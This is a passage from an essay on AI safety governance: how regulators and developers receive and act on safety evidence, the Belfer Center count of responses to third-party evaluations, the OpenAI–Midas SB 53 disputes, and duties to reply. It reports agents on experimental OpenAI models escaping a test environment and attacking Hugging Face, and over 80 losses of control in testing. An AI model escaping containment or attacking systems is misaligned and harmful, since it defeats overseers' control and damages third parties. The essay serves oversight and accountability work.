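Before opening a submission, a recipient can write down which results would change her decision. For Heron, an official might write that she will refuse if any attempt succeeds with a skilled person helping, and will accept sub-claim 2 if a second team with a better harness also fails 200 times. If she can't think of any such result, her agency should give the file to someone else. The same exercise shows a developer whether more evidence is worth producing. A recipient who asks for a far stronger result has a strong prior, while one who would accept the same result from someone else distrusts the sender.

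The best experimental support for this comes from a follow-up to the death-penalty study, in which Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found that telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. Telling them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed it. Writing down the conditions in advance makes the recipient consider that question before she knows the result. No list covers every surprise, and a developer that learns of the list can work to satisfy it, so the recipient should keep it private and be free to depart from it, as long as she records why.

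She can also form her own judgement before she learns the developer's. Nuclear inspectors already list what a good submission should contain before reading one, and a reviewer of a risk report could go further. A colleague would give her the methods and results without the ratings or summary, and she would write down her own rating before seeing the developer's. The fingerprint studies suggest that this matters most when the other opinion is emphatic. The review can't be fully blind, since a developer that asks to release a model evidently thinks it safe enough. This approach also doesn't correct for selective results, because the reviewer still sees only what the developer decided to measure.

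Someone can also take on the job of arguing that the system is unsafe, as Barrett's team did with its counter-cases. The software company BlackBerry QNX has tried this on its own product. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) for an operating system used in safety-critical equipment, and all of them satisfied its auditors. For the 2018 case it told its engineers to record every doubt they could think of and then try to eliminate each one. Hobbs reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) that they found more than twenty problems the earlier work had missed.

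Some of the problems came to light because staff were asked a different question. They had always said yes when asked whether programmers published the results of an automatic code check with each change, and an audit of random samples found the same. But when they were asked whether they could think of a time this had not happened, some said that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising a change. This had worried them for some time, but had never seemed serious enough to report.

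This is one company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. A seventh review of the same product might have found some of the problems whatever method it used. But six professional cases and their audits had missed them, and engineers who already knew about one problem mentioned it only when someone asked for bad news.

An assigned critic may be less useful than one who sincerely disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups produced more original thinking when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. People may discount objections they know the speaker was told to make. QNX seems to have avoided this problem by asking a question that drew out doubts its engineers really held. A regulator could draw out similar doubts by interviewing the developer's testers without their managers and asking each one for the weakest point in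 the report.

When a recipient is already sure that a system is dangerous, the critic should argue for release. An agency whose staff all expect the worst should ask one of them to write the strongest case for release, looking first for someone who believes it.

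## Recipients who do not act on what they receive

An official can believe a report and still not act on it, and more evidence is then of little use. Suppose a researcher finds that a novice working with Heron can take over a network, and sends the evidence to a regulator that is 90% likely to believe it but only 10% likely to act if it does. The chance of action is 9%. Evidence that was certain to convince the regulator would raise that to 10%, while instead making a convinced regulator 30% likely to act would raise it to 27%.

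Outside evaluators often send such findings to the developer, because the developer can change its model faster than a regulator can order it to.

### Why recipients do nothing

Some recipients lack the power to act. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply to the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote it, considers that a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

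On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is seeking, among other things, $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the practices. SB 53 allows a much larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation, but penalties are all the state can seek under it. Under the older laws, a judge could also make OpenAI change how it tests its models. Officials who say they lack the power to act may therefore have it under laws they haven't considered.

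Lack of staff or expertise is harder to document. Nobody seems to have published a case in which an agency received an AI safety document and failed to act because it had no one who could understand it. Agencies have little reason to admit this, so the absence of published cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The indirect evidence includes a recommendation from IFP, a think tank, that Congress give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

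A recipient can also refuse to engage. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, so the investigation still produced information the public did not have. The refusal is so far only an allegation, and OpenAI disputes it. The company says that it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking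 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Sometimes the recipient responds but disputes the standard. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without extra measures required by the company's own safety framework. The dispute was over whether the framework required those measures only for models with enough autonomy. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous when they were not. Midas argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Midas has the stronger argument on that point, because a company that interprets its own vague promise afterwards can nearly always choose an interpretation under which it complied.

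The last kind of recipient accepts a finding and does nothing. No AI case seems to be clearly documented, since that would require evidence that the recipient both accepted the finding and failed to act on it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of its agents' escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but if OpenAI missed the signs, it had not accepted a finding.

### How often companies respond in public

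In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count the responses to third-party evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate public response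 from the company.

The 86% depends heavily on what counts as a response. The company must have made a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It must also have documented the mitigation publicly and explicitly credited the finding. Suppose an evaluator tells Heron's developer that a novice can use the model to take over a network:

| What Heron's developer does | Does it count as a response? |
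|---|---|
| Adds a filter and publicly credits the evaluator's finding | Yes, if the filter is proportionate to the risk |
| Announces the same filter without mentioning the finding | No |
| Adds the same filter privately | No |
| Thanks the evaluator publicly and promises to look into it | No |
| Does nothing | No |

Users are equally safe in the first three cases, but the study counts only one of them, so it doesn't show how often companies fixed the problems. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, since describing a fix can help an attacker get round it and admitting a fault can help someone suing them. They also have a reason to publicise fixes, because it makes them look responsible, and nobody outside the companies knows which reasons matter more to them.

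The coding could also overcount responses. If a company credited an evaluator for a fix it had already planned, that would count as a response even though the finding changed nothing. Timing also matters, because a company that received a finding in August 2026 had less than four months to respond before the study came out, while one that received a finding in 2023 had years.

Given these limits, Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That is troubling for a regulator even if private fixes are common, because an official who wants to know whether a company dealt with a known danger will usually find no public answer and have to ask the company. Companies could provide this evidence with little effort by publishing a line for each finding with the fix, its date and the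 evaluator's name.

Binding action by policymakers was rarer still in the study. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but binding action in only one case. Unpublished action is less likely to explain this result than it is for companies, because governments normally publish binding rules and orders. A finding can still influence an official without appearing in any document, and many of the findings concerned faults that a company could fix without a new rule. Even so, evaluators have very little precedent for expecting a report to lead to binding government action.

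### The risk tiers OpenAI did not publish

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation relied on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to satisfy the law. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model). It divides most of these risks into tiers one to three.

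Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving a tier for any of them. Midas says that OpenAI committed to these assessments and that SB 53 requires it to keep that commitment.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. The company said the older policy remained the foundation of its approach and that the new one explained how its practices fit the law. This answer is inadequate because the two policies cover different risks. As Midas points out, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the attack on Hugging Face had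 just demonstrated.

The new framework supports Midas more on assessment than on publication. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each risk when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also promises to document a justification for accepting risk, which is weaker than promising to publish one.

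SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring a large developer to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, there should be a summary, and if it did not, it has to explain how omitting the assessment fits its framework. OpenAI might reply that a passage elsewhere in the system card is the summary, or that using the tiers was not practicable. Either reply could be correct, and an official could settle the matter with a short letter asking for the assessment.

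No such letter is on the public record. The California Attorney General's office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident and monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. It does not appear to have announced any action on the missing tiers. In the introduction to the November complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, but the accusation concerns the safety of its tests and mentions neither SB 53 nor the tiers.

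The office may be looking into the tiers privately, it may think the claim is weak, or it may prefer to spend its lawyers' time on an attack that happened rather than on missing labels. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Midas has no obvious way to find out which explanation is right, and it can't bring the case itself because only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

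### Duties to answer and follow up

Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American law already contains examples:

| Duty | An existing rule | How a recipient can satisfy it without fixing much |
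|---|---|---|
| Reply with reasons | Anyone may ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act against a plant, and the agency must explain a refusal in writing | Refuse and give thin reasons |
| Meet a deadline | The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board | Refuse on time |
| Verify the fix | The Food and Drug Administration closes a warning letter only after checking that the company made the corrections | Correct only what the letter names |
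| Follow up | The transport board tracks its recommendations and publicly rates the responses | Leave the recommendation open for years |
| Escalate | An accountant who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company, and sees no remedy, must report it to the board; if the board does not tell the securities regulator, the accountant must resign or do so | Start a remedy that looks adequate |

The transport board is the closest model for AI evaluators because it can't order anyone to do anything. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations, and its influence comes from the quality of its work and the requirement that others respond publicly. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR are in a similar position, except that companies have no general duty to respond to them.

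A duty to reply would help most with recipients who refuse to engage or dispute the standard. A refusal would become a dated breach, and a company that disputed the standard would have to write down its reading, which would bind it at the next release. The duty would do little for a recipient without power or staff. An agency with too few specialists could meet every deadline by sending polite letters without acting on the reports, and writing those letters would leave less time to read reports.

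Checking a fix takes less work than one might expect, provided the evaluator only wants to know whether anything changed. Suppose an attack on Heron's safeguards worked in 20% of attempts before the fix. If nothing had changed, the chance of 14 failures in a row would be

$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.044$$

so 14 clean attempts are fairly strong evidence that the developer did something. They don't establish that the problem is gone. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need 300 clean attempts to bound the success rate at 1%. An evaluator should also vary the attack, because a developer can easily block the exact wording in a report while leaving the weakness in place.

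Proposals for AI have begun to include some of these duties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a company, recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly. It argues that public recommendations and developers' responses support accountability, and that a detailed report lets readers judge whether the proposed action is adequate. But detailed reports take longer to prepare and are more likely to expose a vulnerability. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that evaluators send their full findings, including confidential material, to an oversight body as well as to the company, so the company would know that another organization had a record of any fix it promised.

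None of this has been properly tested in AI. The comparison with other industries is encouraging, but those industries also have licences, inspectors and decades of case law. A duty to reply may work there because recipients know that enforcement could follow. If a legislature copied only the duty to reply, recipients might respond without fixing the problems.

### When the recipient will not cooperate

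A submitter can't create such duties alone, but can make it harder for the recipient to do nothing. The easiest way is to state the decision it wants. If an evaluator writes to Heron's developer that the findings are "deeply concerning", the developer can reply that it takes safety seriously. It is better to write: "Please remove Heron's access to network tools for unverified users by 1 March, or tell us in writing why you will not." The developer can agree, refuse or ignore this request, and anyone can later see which it did.

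To name a decision, the submitter must also find out what the recipient is able to decide. A request that the Attorney General block a release under SB 53 would fail however good the evidence was, but his office might agree to ask OpenAI for one assessment. A developer can also meet a narrow request without removing the danger. Heron's developer could remove the network tools, as the evaluator asked, and the same novice could still succeed with tools downloaded elsewhere. The letter should therefore state the harm to prevent as well as the step requested.

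Publishing brings in other people who may act, such as customers, journalists and legislators. OpenAI responded to Midas's September allegation with a statement that is now on record, and it would find it hard to claim later that nobody had pointed out the missing tiers. But companies often respond to publication with just a general statement of confidence. Findings that make a good story also tend to get more attention than duller ones that may matter more, and publishing details of a working attack can help criminals before the company has fixed the weakness.

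Many evaluators are not free to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that an exit clause in an evaluator's contract may make a company more willing to take part but lets it prevent adverse findings from coming out at all. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and be open about their findings and the terms of their work. Evaluators are in the best position to insist on these conditions before they start, because the company has more reason to refuse once they have found something serious.

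If the first recipient does nothing, the submitter can go to another body with different powers. If a company ignored a finding, a prosecutor, an insurer, a large customer or a regulator in another country may still be interested in it. The European AI Office, for example, can demand documents that Californian officials can't obtain under SB 53. But the new recipient may have the same shortage of staff, or may assume that the first is handling the matter. The submitter should also send the earlier correspondence, so that the second recipient can see what the first was asked to do and when.

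Employees face greater risks. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared, but other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

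An employee's legal protection can also depend on which second body they choose. SB 53's protection for safety staff covers reports to the Attorney General. It does not clearly extend to staff who send evidence to a private evaluator, even though the evaluator may understand that evidence better than the Attorney General's office. An employee would be wise to get legal advice before choosing between the two.
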